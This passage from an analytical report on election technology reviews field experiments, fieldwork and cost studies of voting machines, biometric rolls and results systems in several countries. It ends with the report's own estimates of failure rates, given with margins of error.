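Michael Callen, Clark Gibson, Danielle Jung and James Long tested the idea again in Uganda's 2011 presidential election (*Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*, 2016). In a nationwide sample of polling stations, they gave randomly chosen officers a letter saying that someone would photograph the tally with a smartphone and compare it with the official result.

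Officers who got the letter were more likely to post their tallies, as the law required. President Museveni's share of the vote was lower at their stations. Their sheets also had fewer totals with neighbouring digits in sequence, which the researchers treat as a sign of invented numbers. Each measure has an innocent explanation, but the letters were assigned at random, so they probably caused the changes, rather than some difference between the stations. Having the same result from a second country is useful, though two of the four researchers had also run the Afghan trial.

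A newer and much larger trial relied on voters instead of researchers. Before Colombia's 2019 local elections, Natalia Garbiras-Díaz and Mateo Montenegro used Facebook advertisements to encourage more than four million people to report irregularities. In some randomly chosen places, they also told candidates about the campaign in advance. *All Eyes on Them* (2022) found that the advertisements increased reports, reduced irregularities, and lowered the vote for candidates who depended on irregularities.

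In *Cell Phone Access and Election Fraud* (2021), Robert Gonzalez uses mobile phone coverage during Afghanistan's 2009 presidential election as a natural experiment. He compares polling centres just inside the coverage area with those just outside it, and finds that the share of fraudulent votes was about four percentage points lower inside. People can use phones to report fraud as it happens, and the electoral commission did not have to buy them.

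### Effects on trust in government

Three months after the Afghan election, researchers surveyed people who lived near the centres in the photograph trial. *Election Fairness and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan* (2019), by Eli Berman and colleagues, analyses the answers. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Election Fraud and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan*, that people near warned centres were 3.6 percentage points more likely to say they would take a dispute to the police. They were also 4.1 points more likely to hold members of parliament responsible for public services, which 18 per cent of people elsewhere did.

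These changes are modest, and it is unclear how they came about, since residents had not read the letters. They may have noticed that the tally sheet was still on the wall in the morning, or that nobody had stolen the ballot boxes. The survey asked about opinions, which can change within months, and it provides little evidence of whether people later behaved differently towards the state.

An experiment in Kenya suggests that technology can also damage trust. Before the 2013 election, the electoral commission sent text messages to a random selection of almost two million registered voters to encourage them to vote. Benjamin Marx, Vincent Pons and Tavneet Suri report in *Voter Mobilisation and Trust in Electoral Institutions* (2021) that the messages slightly increased turnout but lowered trust in the commission afterwards, especially among supporters of the losing side. They argue that the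 messages raised expectations, which were disappointed when the electronic system the commission had promised failed. The trial randomised the messages but not the failure, so this explanation is plausible but unproven, though it still gives commissions a reason to promise less.

### Voting machines in Brazil and India

Voters in Brazil had to write a candidate's name or number on paper ballots, which was hard for people who could barely read. Electronic machines let voters use a keypad instead and showed the candidate's photograph before they confirmed their choice. In 1998 Brazil did not have enough machines for everyone, so most states used them only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters.

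Thomas Fujiwara used that cutoff in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015). In state legislature elections, the share of votes that were valid was about 12 percentage points higher in municipalities just above the cutoff than in those just below it. There was no such gap in 1994, when everyone voted on paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines, so some other difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain it. The machines in effect gave the vote to about one in eight of the people who turned out, mostly people with little education.

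Fujiwara then compared states to see what the new voters gained. States where more people lived in places above the cutoff moved to machines faster. As machines spread, states spent about a third more on health care. The share of underweight babies among less-educated mothers fell by about half a percentage point, with no similar change among better-educated mothers. This second set of results is less certain than the first because Brazil has only 27 states to compare, counting the federal district, and other policies may have changed at the same time.

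India introduced its machines in stages, and researchers have compared places that got them early with places that got them later. If turnout fell by five points in the early places and two points in the later ones over the same period, the estimated effect of the machines is a three-point fall. This method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is a stronger assumption than Fujiwara's cutoff requires.

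Sisir Debnath, Mudit Kapoor and Shamika Ravi studied Indian state elections in *The Impact of Electronic Voting Machines on Electoral Frauds, Democracy, and Development* (2017). They found that turnout fell by about 3.5 per cent after the machines were introduced, mostly in states with a history of rigging, and they interpret this as a fall in fake votes. The machines slow down ballot stuffing because each accepts no more than five votes a minute. A gang that seizes a polling station therefore needs over three hours to add 1,000 votes, which would take minutes with paper ballots.

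Zuheir Desai and Alexander Lee were less sure about fraud. In *Technology and Protest* (2021), they compared the national elections of 1999, when 45 of 543 constituencies had machines, and 2004, when all did. Invalid votes fell from about 2 per cent to almost none, because voters cannot spoil a ballot on the machines. Votes for minor candidates rose by a similar amount, which suggests that many people had been spoiling their ballots in protest. The evidence that turnout fell was ambiguous. India's machines therefore almost certainly ended invalid votes and may have reduced fraud.

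### When fraud moves elsewhere

Trials compare treated places with untreated ones, so they can exaggerate an effect if cheats move to the untreated places. Suppose 100 polling stations would each have ten fake votes without observers, and placing observers at 50 of them shifts four fake votes from each to a different unobserved station. The observed stations now have six fake votes each and the others have 14. Comparing the two groups gives an apparent reduction of eight fake votes per station, although the total is still 1,000.

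Something like this may have happened with Ghana's devices. Unobserved stations had breakdowns in 28.5 per cent of cases where observers were few and about 38 per cent where they were more common, though chance could explain the difference. If both figures are right, raising the share of sampled stations with an observer from 30 to 80 per cent would lower the overall breakdown rate from about 25 to 21 per cent. That is a much smaller drop than one would expect from the simple 18-point gap between observed and unobserved stations.

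In *Electoral fraud or violence*, Joseph Asunka and colleagues report stronger evidence of displacement in the same election. They found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they monitored. In areas that one party dominated, activists used their local networks to move fraud to unobserved stations. In competitive areas, they instead moved violence, which takes less organisation.

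The Afghan letters seem to have had the opposite effect on neighbouring polling centres. Callen and Long found that the best-connected candidates got about seven fewer votes at centres within a kilometre of one that received a letter. Managers may have told each other about the letters and assumed they were next. In an earlier draft, however, Callen and Long had concluded that strong candidates moved their fraud to other places, while weak ones committed it earlier, before officials posted the sheets. The published version dropped that account, and the conclusion is not one to rely on because it changed so much between drafts.

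Cheats in the Afghan trial had little time to adapt, because managers received the letters between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on polling day. A national purchase of election technology gives everyone months of notice. Fredrik Sjoberg's *Autocratic Adaptation* (2014) examined polling stations in Azerbaijan where officials knew there were webcams. Ballot stuffing, which a camera can film, declined, but officials made up for it by falsifying the count.

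Afghanistan's next presidential election, in 2014, suggests a similar limit. According to Callen and Long, monitors used the photograph method at 80 per cent of active polling centres. Fraud claims after the run-off that year were still so serious that officials had to audit every ballot box. Much of the alleged fraud was ballot stuffing, which photographs of tally sheets cannot reveal.

Brazil's gain has lasted because the machines made it easier for voters to vote as they intended, and politicians who preferred the old spoiled ballots had no easy way to bring them back. Equipment that corrects honest mistakes is therefore a safer purchase than equipment that has to stop organised cheating, because cheats will look for the next weak point.

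### Why small trials may look better than national purchases

The Afghan trial cost just over 100,000 US dollars, or a little more than 200 dollars per polling centre. Callen and Long compare this with the largest foreign observer mission, which spent about ten million dollars and reached about 85 centres. But the trial cost so little because it had little to deliver. Staff carried a letter to a manager and returned with a camera. They did not have to run a tender, charge 50,000 tablets or issue passwords to 100,000 officers.

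National systems fail at those tasks. Suppose a device reduces fraud by 25 per cent wherever it works, but works at only 60 per cent of stations. The national reduction is then 15 per cent at best, and less if cheats can tell which stations have broken devices.

Researchers also choose where to work. The Afghan team used only centres with the highest security rating, all in provincial capitals, because it could not safely send staff elsewhere. Fraud may respond differently in districts the government barely controls. The Ghanaian trial left out the capital region and the north, although Golden and colleagues see no reason to expect different results there.

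Chance can also inflate a trial's results. The Afghan estimate that connected candidates lost about five votes has a standard error of about three. If the true effect were only two votes, an estimate this noisy would be statistically significant only if it came out above five by chance. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published estimates from small trials tend to be too large.

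Independence from election officials may matter even more. Outsiders took the Afghan and Ugandan photographs, and officials could not stop them from comparing the figures. A commission that buys its own equipment may be the body that most needs monitoring, but it can withhold the data, as Kenya's did with its server logs in 2017.

Scale does have some advantages. If every station has a working camera, fraud cannot move to an unwatched one. If managers warn each other, as they may have done in Afghanistan, a national programme could also deter more fraud than the trial measured. Brazil and India show that national purchases can have large effects, but neither is a fragile state, and both have capable electoral commissions. Both also introduced their machines slowly. Brazil began with its largest cities in 1996 and reached the whole country in 2000, while India first tried its machines in one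 constituency in 1982 and did not use them nationwide until 2004.

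## Fieldwork and cost studies on why systems fail and are bought again

Kenya's voter identification devices and results system failed in March 2013. Four years later the electoral commission bought a completely new system for more than 40 million euros. Experiments can show what such equipment does but not why a commission would buy it again, so researchers have interviewed politicians, officials and suppliers and read the contracts.

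### The argument from Kenya, Ghana and Uganda

Cheeseman and colleagues argue that countries adopt election technology because of its appeal rather than its record. They say the technology then draws money and attention away from ordinary safeguards, such as observers and party agents, so an election is more vulnerable when the technology fails than if it had never been used. They rely on surveys, interviews, observer reports and their own experience watching elections in Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and Nigeria.

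The evidence for the first premise, about appeal, is mostly what people say. In October 2017, a month after Kenya's Supreme Court annulled an election that had used digital technology, 58 per cent of Kenyans told the polling company Ipsos that such elections are "always more free and fair". A former Ghanaian member of parliament hoped for electronic voting because he mistakenly thought Britain used it. These examples show enthusiasm, but a public poll is weak evidence of why a commission signs a contract. An opposition party that cannot choose the commissioners may also ask for machines because it can ask for little else.

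The second premise is that technology cannot make up for a weak or partisan commission, because the technology itself needs a capable and independent commission to run it. Cheeseman and colleagues compare Ghana with Kenya. Ghana's commission improved its training and procedures after 2012 and had far fewer problems in 2016. In Kenya, domestic observers found that the new devices failed to verify voters at only 4.8 per cent of stations in August 2017, which is low enough to pass the technical test. But about a quarter of the scanned results forms were missing when the commission announced the winner. Senior officials' passwords had been used thousands of times, possibly by other people, and the commission's acting head of information technology had been murdered the week before the vote. One commissioner and then the chairperson later complained of political interference.

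Uganda's 2016 election is their example of equipment that worked without making the election fair. They judge biometric registration and verification "generally successful", so 2016 counts as a successful delivery of the technology. Yet the police arrested the main opposition candidate, and turnout in the ruling party's strongholds was implausibly high.

The third premise is about the human monitoring that countries give up. Kenya had about 17,000 domestic observers in 2007 and just over 7,000 in 2013. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the European Union sent 300 observers in 2006 but only 112 in 2011, when donors were also paying for biometric registration. Kenya's opposition had no agent at more than 10 per cent of polling stations in 2013, so when the electronic systems collapsed it struggled to find evidence for its claims of rigging. By contrast, Ghana's opposition distrusted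 the electoral commission in 2016, so it trained its own agents and soon had a full set of results with photographs of the forms.

This last premise matters most to the conclusion and has the weakest support. Cheeseman and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in observer numbers does not prove that the equipment caused it. Officials said they wanted a smaller and better organised team after the chaotic monitoring of 2007. Middlemen also took some of the money for the Kenyan opposition's agents, which could have happened in an election run entirely on paper. The best evidence comes from donor staff in Kenya and Zimbabwe, who told the researchers that buying equipment left less money for observers.

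They also concede that many of these elections would probably have been no better without the technology. If so, the equipment wasted money but did not make those elections worse. It is plausible that the technology left Kenya's 2013 election more exposed, but this is unproven for elections elsewhere.

### Chad's biometric roll

A government may also benefit from technology that does not stop fraud, as Debos (2021) argues about Chad in *Biometrics and the disciplining of democracy*. Debos did fieldwork there before, during and after the April 2016 presidential election, and interviewed politicians, activists, election officials, diplomats and people from the biometrics industry.

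Chad's president, Idriss Déby, had taken power by force, and the opposition had been boycotting the votes he held. In August 2007 the main opposition parties agreed to take part again in exchange for several reforms. One was a biometric voter roll, which European diplomats had encouraged. Another was to take the army and party politics out of the public administration, which the government never did. The biometric roll arrived only in 2015 and cost about 24.5 million euros, or a little under four euros for each of 6.3 million voters.

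The roll was probably better than the previous one. The number of registered voters stagnated or fell in some of the president's eastern strongholds and grew strongly in the south, where the opposition was popular. Women's share of the roll rose from 43 to 52 per cent. Voters also got a free card that the police accepted as identification, in a country where fewer than 30 per cent of adults had a national identity card.

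None of this made the result credible. Reported turnout in Déby's home department was 106.71 per cent. In the Borkou region, only 79 of 22,096 voters supposedly chose someone else. Soldiers voted a day early in front of their officers, and the authorities detained a few dozen of them for choosing another candidate. Déby won in the first round with 60 per cent, and France, which had a military base in Chad, accepted the result.

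Debos concludes that the roll was a political success for Déby because it brought his opponents back into the election and made the state look modern without threatening his hold on power. The neglected reforms support this reading. The government's refusal to buy fingerprint readers for polling day is weaker evidence, because European diplomats and UN experts also thought the readers were unnecessary and likely to cause delays. Déby benefited from the roll, but that does not prove he bought it expecting it to fail.

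### Contracts and the wish to look modern

Acheampong gives two reasons why African leaders keep investing in election technology. They can use the public contracts to enrich or reward allies, a form of rent-seeking, and they want to look modern, which pleases donors and gives domestic critics something they have asked for. Ghana, for example, introduced biometric verification in 2012 under heavy pressure from opposition parties and civil society groups.

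Most of the evidence of rent-seeking consists of accusations in the press and by watchdogs. Congo's commission bought its 2018 voting machines for about $160 million without the open tender the law normally requires. It said there was no time for one, which is a legal ground for an exemption. In Ghana, the think tank IMANI called the $56 million purchase of new kits in 2020 a "sham tender", but no formal investigation found corruption. A rushed but honest commission would also be expected to sign expensive contracts with few bidders, so we cannot tell from them how often greed was the motive.

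Corruption can cause technical failure as well as waste. Cheeseman and colleagues point out that a contract awarded corruptly may go to an unqualified company, and that rerunning the tender uses up the time for testing. A scandal can also destroy trust in the commission before anyone votes.

Mozambique used the same voter registration supplier again despite complaints. According to Lighthouse Reports' *False Promise of Biometrics*, a journalistic investigation, a printing company with ties to the ruling party brought in the South African firm Laxton to supply registration kits in 2018. Registration produced inflated voter numbers in areas that favoured the ruling party. In 2023 Laxton won a new $127 million contract without competition, although internal documents recorded serious doubts within the electoral body about its equipment and price. Laxton called some of the allegations "isolated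 incidents" that did not reflect the system's overall reliability, according to Biometric Update's *Report blames biometrics for Mozambique poll irregularities, Laxton hits back*.

*The invention of a market* (Debos, 2023) finds that donors and election experts, as well as suppliers, shaped demand for election technology in Africa. It draws on interviews and a database of the election technology in each African country and the companies that sold it. *A Postcolonial Card Cartel* (Debos, 2025) traces the dominance of European companies, especially French ones in former French colonies, and finds that African states increasingly depend on such firms to run elections and identify citizens.

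Some governments buy election technology again because nobody maintained the last voter roll. Chad's "permanent" electronic roll of 2011 was never updated. Gelb and Diofasi report that Tanzania registered 23.2 million voters in four months for its 2015 election, while its national identity programme had enrolled 2.4 million people in four years. This took 8,000 kits, each registering only about 30 people a day. South Africa registers voters continuously, and its technology costs about one dollar per voter over a five-year election cycle.

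### Two verdicts on Ghana's 2012 system

The Dutch company GenKey supplied Ghana's first biometric system. Two years after the 2012 election, Hartgerink and Kevenaar (2014) wrote that Ghana had "successfully deployed" biometric registration and verification for more than 14 million voters. Kevenaar worked for GenKey. But Effah and Debrah (2018), in *Biometric technology for voter identification*, attribute the same system's failure to a lack of real-time connections between registration centres and a national electronic register, and to too little training for the officials who ran the devices.

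The disagreement is partly about what to count. The supplier uses "successfully" to describe both registration, which finished on time, and polling-day verification, which failed both the technical and delivery tests.

Debrah and colleagues also found benefits in a related study with Isaac Owusu-Mensah, which drew on 100 interviews and 500 survey responses. They found that the biometric system had encouraged people to vote, raised confidence and helped against impersonation and multiple voting, even though the election ended in confusion.

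When Ghana used GenKey's biometric equipment again in 2016, the company's chief executive said the country was setting the standard "in terms of scale and frequency", according to Identity Week's *Ghana uses biometric voter verification for third election*. Scale and frequency measure sales and use, and a commission can reuse a poor system because it has already paid for it, so Ghana's reuse doesn't settle whether the equipment worked well.

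### Five causes of failure

Sometimes the equipment cannot do the job. Gelb and Diofasi note that in Zambia the machines could not capture the fingerprints of more than 10 per cent of potential voters. Better training might have helped a little, but it cannot restore worn fingerprints.

Training and logistics cause trouble even when each component works. Malawi hired one company to register voters and another to supply the database for the roll, and their software was incompatible. Making the two systems work together took many months, which left too little time to audit the roll. Uganda's late access codes in 2026 were a similar failure of preparation.

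Late contracting is best documented in Kenya. The commission invited bids for registration kits on 26 March 2012 and received 29 proposals. Four committees reached three different conclusions about who should win, and the chief executive cancelled the tender on 30 July. The Canadian government then arranged a purchase from the French company Safran Morpho, one of the original bidders, without a new competition. With less time left, the commission needed 15,000 kits instead of 9,750. At the contract price of about 5,000 dollars each, the extra kits cost about 26 million dollars. In 2025, Honduras also signed its results contract late.

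The law can turn a technical fault into a cancelled election. Kenya's Supreme Court let the 2013 election stand although the transmission of results had collapsed. It annulled the 2017 election, in which much more of the system had worked; by then, the law had made transmission compulsory. Parliament had also abolished the manual backup in 2016, but the ruling party later insisted on restoring one over the opposition's protests.

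Deliberate interference can look like any of the other causes. Cheeseman and colleagues cite research on Mozambique's 2014 election that found the government had suppressed registration in opposition areas by sending them inadequate equipment and poorly trained teams. A visitor to one centre would have seen only a bad kit and a confused operator, but the pattern across districts revealed the interference. The evidence of sabotage in Ghana's 2012 election is more ambiguous.

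Most failures have more than one cause. In Kenya, a cancelled tender delayed the kits. Separately, there was too little time to test the results system, so nobody discovered before polling day that the server could not handle the data. Lateness is probably more important than a simple count of causes would suggest, because it removes the chance to find other faults.

### How much good the technology has to do to pay for itself

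Despite this record, Gelb and Diofasi argue that biometric technology can be worth its price because violence after an election is so expensive. They treat the technology as a kind of insurance. Let *T* be its cost, *C* the cost of post-election violence, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chance of violence without and with the technology. The purchase pays for itself if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* > *T*,

so the chance of violence has to fall by at least *T*/*C*.

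Kenya's biometric technology cost 106.2 million dollars in 2013, made up of a 75-million-dollar contract and 31.2 million in loan costs. If violence would cost 5 per cent of that year's GDP, or about 2.76 billion dollars, the technology would have to lower the chance of violence by 3.85 percentage points to break even (106.2 million divided by 2.76 billion), for example from 20 per cent to just over 16.

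Gelb and Diofasi made the same calculation for 12 countries. The last three columns give the required fall in percentage points if violence costs 1, 5 or 10 per cent of GDP:

| Country and election | Technology cost (million US dollars) | 1% of GDP | 5% of GDP | 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin 2011 | 13.0 | 17.76 | 3.55 | 1.78 |
| Burkina Faso 2012 | 23.0 | 21.44 | 4.29 | 2.14 |
| Cameroon 2013 | 15.0 | 5.07 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
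| Côte d'Ivoire 2010 | 266.0 | Cannot break even | 21.38 | 10.69 |
| DR Congo 2011 | 58.0 | 22.45 | 4.49 | 2.24 |
| Ghana 2012 | 70.0 | 16.77 | 3.35 | 1.68 |
| Kenya 2013 | 106.2 | 19.23 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Mali 2013 | 14.3 | 13.07 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| Nigeria 2015 | 200.0 | 3.52 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Sierra Leone 2012 | 18.6 | 52.69 | 10.54 | 5.27 |
| Tanzania 2015 | 72.0 | 14.98 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Zambia 2011 | 14.7 | 6.20 | 1.24 | 0.62 |

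In the middle scenario, 10 of the 12 countries need a fall of less than five points to break even. Some of the costs are uncertain. Nigeria's is a guess, set at a third of the total election budget because that share is typical elsewhere. Estimates for Côte d'Ivoire range from 100 to 266 million dollars, and using the lower figure would reduce its break-even fall from 21 points to 8.

The 5 per cent scenario may understate the loss from a crisis as bad as Kenya's in 2007–08. One study that Gelb and Diofasi cite implies that the violence cost Kenya more than eight billion dollars over four years, about a fifth of its 2007 GDP. With a loss of eight billion, the 2013 technology would have broken even by lowering the chance of violence by only 1.3 percentage points. But the full cost of registering voters in 2013, including staff and other expenses, was 149.7 million dollars. Counting all of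 it would raise the break-even point in the 5 per cent scenario to 5.4 points, though paper registration would also have cost money.

A system that usually fails can pass this kind of test. Suppose Kenya's technology had a one-in-four chance of working, and would lower the chance of violence by 20 percentage points if it did. The average reduction would be five points, more than the 3.85 required. That reduction would be worth about 138 million dollars, compared with a purchase price of 106 million.

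This result assumes that a failed system does no harm. If each failure instead raised the chance of violence by two points, the three-in-four chance of failure would add 1.5 points on average. The net reduction would then be 3.5 points, and the purchase would lose money.

### Whether technology makes violence less likely

Gelb and Diofasi show that bad elections and unrest go together. Riots or protests followed 23 per cent of elections in poorer countries between 1990 and 2006, and almost 80 per cent of those protests involved allegations of fraud. For biometrics to reduce unrest, the technology has to reduce fraud, and losers have to believe that it did and stay peaceful as a result. Gelb and Diofasi do not estimate how much biometrics changes the chance of violence. Their 2016 paper also does not establish that it makes no significant difference, although Debos cites them for that claim.

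Nigeria is the most encouraging case. Riots after its 2011 election killed about 800 people, and many observers feared worse in 2015, but the president lost and power changed hands peacefully. Politicians on the winning side credited the new voter cards and readers. However, Cheeseman and colleagues cite EU observers who found that 91 per cent of the machines did not consistently verify voters' identities. The peace also depended on the president's willingness to accept defeat.

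Other cases do not fit the theory so well. Kenya's 2013 election was far calmer than the one before it even though the technology broke down, so working technology cannot explain the calm. All parties in Côte d'Ivoire had accepted the biometric roll, but the country still went back to war when the loser of the 2010 election refused to leave office. Interruptions to electronic results fed the suspicion behind deadly protests in Honduras in 2017 and Bolivia in 2019. A reporter who investigated Mozambique's registration system told the journalists' network GIJN that the system's effects correlated with much higher levels of election violence, although that does not show which caused which.

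Better data may not resolve this soon. A researcher would need to compare about 1,400 elections with the technology and 1,400 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 16 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Acheampong's dataset has 120 presidential elections from two decades. A benefit large enough to justify the purchase could therefore go undetected, and so could a harm of the same size.

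The model also compares buying the technology only with buying nothing. Gelb and Diofasi say that biometrics may not be the cheapest way to make an election credible, and mention voter education, stronger courts and indelible ink as alternatives. If Kenya could have achieved the same four-point reduction by spending 20 million dollars on observers, the kits would have been a poor choice despite passing the break-even test. The claim that technology crowds out observers matters most here because, if it is true, buying the kits made the better option harder to afford.

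### Which countries are suitable

Gelb and Diofasi recommend the technology only for countries between two extremes. In an established democracy, the chance of violence may already be below the break-even figure, so the technology could not reduce it enough to cover its cost. Where rulers will not accept defeat, a clean voter roll cannot make the result credible. Gelb and Diofasi cite Zimbabwe, where the government had jailed and tortured opponents, and Côte d'Ivoire, where the parties disagreed about who was a citizen.

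Biometrics suit countries where politicians want to win an election that others recognise as fair, the opposition can campaign and reach the media, and most people agree on who may vote. The main type of fraud must also be one that biometrics can detect, and the commission needs the staff, power supply and time to run the system. Gelb and Diofasi do not list such countries, but treat Ghana, Nigeria in 2015 and Pakistan's 2012 electoral roll as encouraging examples.

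They would also have donors ask opposition parties whether the technology would solve the most serious problem if it worked. That question alone would not have ruled out Chad, where the opposition was among the strongest supporters of biometrics, but the condition about free campaigning would have. Kenya is harder to classify because it had real competition and an active opposition throughout, yet its results system failed on delivery in 2013 and 2017 and passed in 2022.

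Cheeseman and colleagues reach a similar but more pessimistic view, that the technology helps most where the electoral commission is already independent and least where elections most need improvement. Both approaches require a donor to judge, before signing the contract, whether the people in power would accept losing. Many experts expected Nigeria's 2015 election to end in violence, and a donor who relied on their forecasts might have refused to fund the technology in one of the countries better suited to it.

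## Estimating how often the systems failed

The break-even example for Kenya used an invented one-in-four chance of success. Counting the verdicts on voter rolls, polling-station checks, voting and counting machines, and results systems gives a more realistic but still rough figure.

### Fifty deployments

The coding was done for this report, and nobody has repeated it independently. Each case is one new voter roll, or one kind of equipment used in one election, so an election with several systems counts more than once. Borderline passes count as passes.

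The estimate excludes the Dominican Republic's machines in 2020, Nigeria's results system in 2023 and Venezuela's machines in 2024 because these cases came up only for what went wrong in them. Evidence from Cheeseman and colleagues changed two verdicts from unclear to pass, for Kenya's 2017 identification devices on the technical test and Uganda's 2016 devices on the delivery test.

Each cell gives passes, failures and unclear cases, in that order:

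| Equipment | Cases | Technical test | Delivery test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter rolls | 11 | 1 / 2 / 8 | 5 / 6 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 9 |
| Polling-station checks | 15 | 2 / 4 / 9 | 7 / 6 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Voting and counting machines | 13 | 7 / 0 / 6 | 10 / 3 / 0 | 9 / 4 / 0 |
| Results systems | 11 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 9 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 2 |
| All | 50 | 13 / 10 / 27 | 24 / 24 / 2 | 16 / 8 / 26 |

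Delivery is nearly always clear, because postponements and returns to paper are public. The other two tests are undecided in more than half of the cases, because few commissions publish breakdown rates and even fewer measured the original problem before buying equipment to fix it.

### Failure rates and margins of error

The simplest failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of decided cases. With so few cases it needs a margin of error, and the usual textbook formula is unreliable here. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that with 23 cases and a true rate of 50 per cent, the textbook "95 per cent" interval contains the true rate only 90.7 per cent of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either the Wilson interval or a very similar Bayesian one. If *X* of *n* decided cases failed, *p* = *X*/*n* and *z*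 = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(*X* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± [*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)] × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/(4*n*)).

On the technical test, 10 of 23 decided cases failed, so *p* is 0.435. Since *z*² is 3.84, the midpoint is (10 + 1.92)/(23 + 3.84), or 0.444. The term in square brackets is 1.96 × 4.80/26.84, or 0.350. The last square root is √(0.246 + 0.042), or 0.536. Multiplying 0.350 by 0.536 gives 0.188, so the interval runs from 0.256 to 0.632, or 26 to 63 per cent.

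The unclear cases add a separate uncertainty, so the last two columns of the next table give the failure rate if all of them were passes and if all of them were failures.

| Test and equipment | Failed, of those decided | Rate | 95% interval | If unclear cases passed | If unclear cases failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical, all** | 10 of 23 | 43% | 26–63% | 20% | 74% |
| Voter rolls | 2 of 3 | 67% | 21–94% | 18% | 91% |
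| Polling-station checks | 4 of 6 | 67% | 30–90% | 27% | 87% |
| Machines | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0–35% | 0% | 46% |
| Results systems | 4 of 7 | 57% | 25–84% | 36% | 73% |
| **Delivery, all** | 24 of 48 | 50% | 36–64% | 48% | 52% |
| Voter rolls | 6 of 11 | 55% | 28–79% | 55% | 55% |
| Polling-station checks | 6 of 13 | 46% | 23–71% | 40% | 53% |
| Machines | 3 of 13 | 23% | 8–50% | 23% | 23% |
| Results systems | 9 of 11 | 82% | 52–95% | 82% | 82% |
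| **Purpose, all** | 8 of 24 | 33% | 18–53% | 16% | 68% |
| Voter rolls | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–66% | 0% | 82% |
| Polling-station checks | None decided | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| Machines | 4 of 13 | 31% | 13–58% | 31% | 31% |
| Results systems | 4 of 9 | 44% | 19–73% | 36% | 55% |

Only the delivery rate is very useful as it stands. About half of these deployments did not go as the commission had planned, and the two unclear cases could change that figure by only two percentage points either way.

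The technical failure rate could be from 20 to 74 per cent, although the extremes are unlikely. Ghana's verification devices probably worked well enough in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Counting those three elections as passes would lower the rate to 10 of 26, or 38 per cent. Other unclear cases, such as Congo's machines in 2023, look more like failures.

The purpose rate is the hardest to interpret because it combines different measures of success. Machines passed if they made results faster, and results systems passed if outsiders could see the tally sheets in time. Commissions bought polling-station devices to stop impersonation and ballot stuffing, but none of those 15 cases has a verdict on whether the devices did so. The 33 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often technology failed to reduce fraud.

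Results systems have the worst delivery record and machines the best, but nearly half of the machine cases are from the Philippines. Machines failed in three of the seven cases from other countries.

Cheeseman and colleagues offer a rough rule that biometric registration works better than verification, because officials have months to register voters but only one day to check them all. The delivery failure rates do not show this, at 55 per cent for rolls and 46 per cent for checks. But four of the six failed rolls (in Côte d'Ivoire, Benin, Nigeria and Kenya) were late rather than unusable. If lateness alone did not count as failure, the rate for rolls would drop to two of 11, or 18 per cent, which fits the rule.

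### Several elections in one country

The Wilson formula assumes the cases are independent, like coin tosses. But elections in the same country usually share an electoral commission, a phone network and many politicians. Kenya's 2013 election alone contributes three delivery failures (the roll, the identification devices and the results system), and a shortage of time contributed to more than one of them.

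Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If each country supplies *m* cases, and the correlation between cases in the same country is *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. A correlation of 0 means one election's outcome doesn't help predict the next in that country, and a correlation of 1 means the outcomes always match. With three elections per country and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, so fifteen elections in five countries provide about as much information as 7.5 independent ones.

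The 48 decided delivery verdicts come from 18 countries, counting Somaliland as one. Kenya has seven and the Philippines six, while five countries have one each. Because these counts vary so much, *m*, the average number of verdicts per country, has to give more weight to countries with more verdicts, which makes it about 3.8. With a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts from the same country, the design effect is 2.4, so the 48 verdicts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. The interval for the delivery rate widens from 36–64 per cent to 30–70 per cent.

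The correlation of 0.5 is only an assumption. Comparing the variation in verdicts between and within countries gives an estimate of about 0.25, which would make the interval 33–67 per cent. Eighteen countries are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, so the intervals in the table are too narrow, especially where one country dominates, as the Philippines does among the machines.

### Fragile and less fragile states

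Only the delivery test has enough verdicts to compare groups of countries. The borderline column contains Benin and Honduras, which left the OECD's high-fragility group in 2025, and Somaliland, which has no rating of its own.

| Delivery failures | Fragile | Less fragile | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter rolls | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Polling-station checks | 5 of 9 | 1 of 4 | – |
| Machines | 3 of 5 | 0 of 8 | – |
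| Results systems | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 17 (18%) | 5 of 6 |

Fragile states had higher failure rates with all four kinds of equipment, so the gap is not simply due to their buying different equipment. The gap also remains however the borderline cases are classified. If they count as fragile, the failure rates are 68 per cent in fragile states and 18 per cent in less fragile ones. If they count as less fragile, the rates are 64 and 35 per cent. Giving every country equal weight, instead of every case, leaves the rates for the two main groups at 64 and 18 per cent.

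However, the less fragile group has only four countries: Bolivia, Ghana, Namibia and the Philippines. With a within-country correlation of 0.5, its 17 cases provide about as much information as six independent ones. The interval around its 18 per cent runs from 3 to 58, and the interval for fragile states runs from 36 to 85. A real difference is likely, but it could be much smaller than 46 points.

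The ratings also come after many of the elections. For each indicator, the OECD uses the latest data available from 2012 to 2023. A country whose election collapsed in 2013 may have a worse political score partly because of what followed. Some of the link between fragility and failure could therefore reflect the election's effect on the rating.

### First use and later use

Almost all the rolls were first attempts, and some of the results series begin after a country's first system, so we can compare first and later uses only for polling-station checks and machines. In these groups, six of nine first uses failed on delivery (67 per cent), compared with three of 17 later uses (18 per cent). Leaving out the Philippines, where none failed, changes the figures to six of eight and three of 12.

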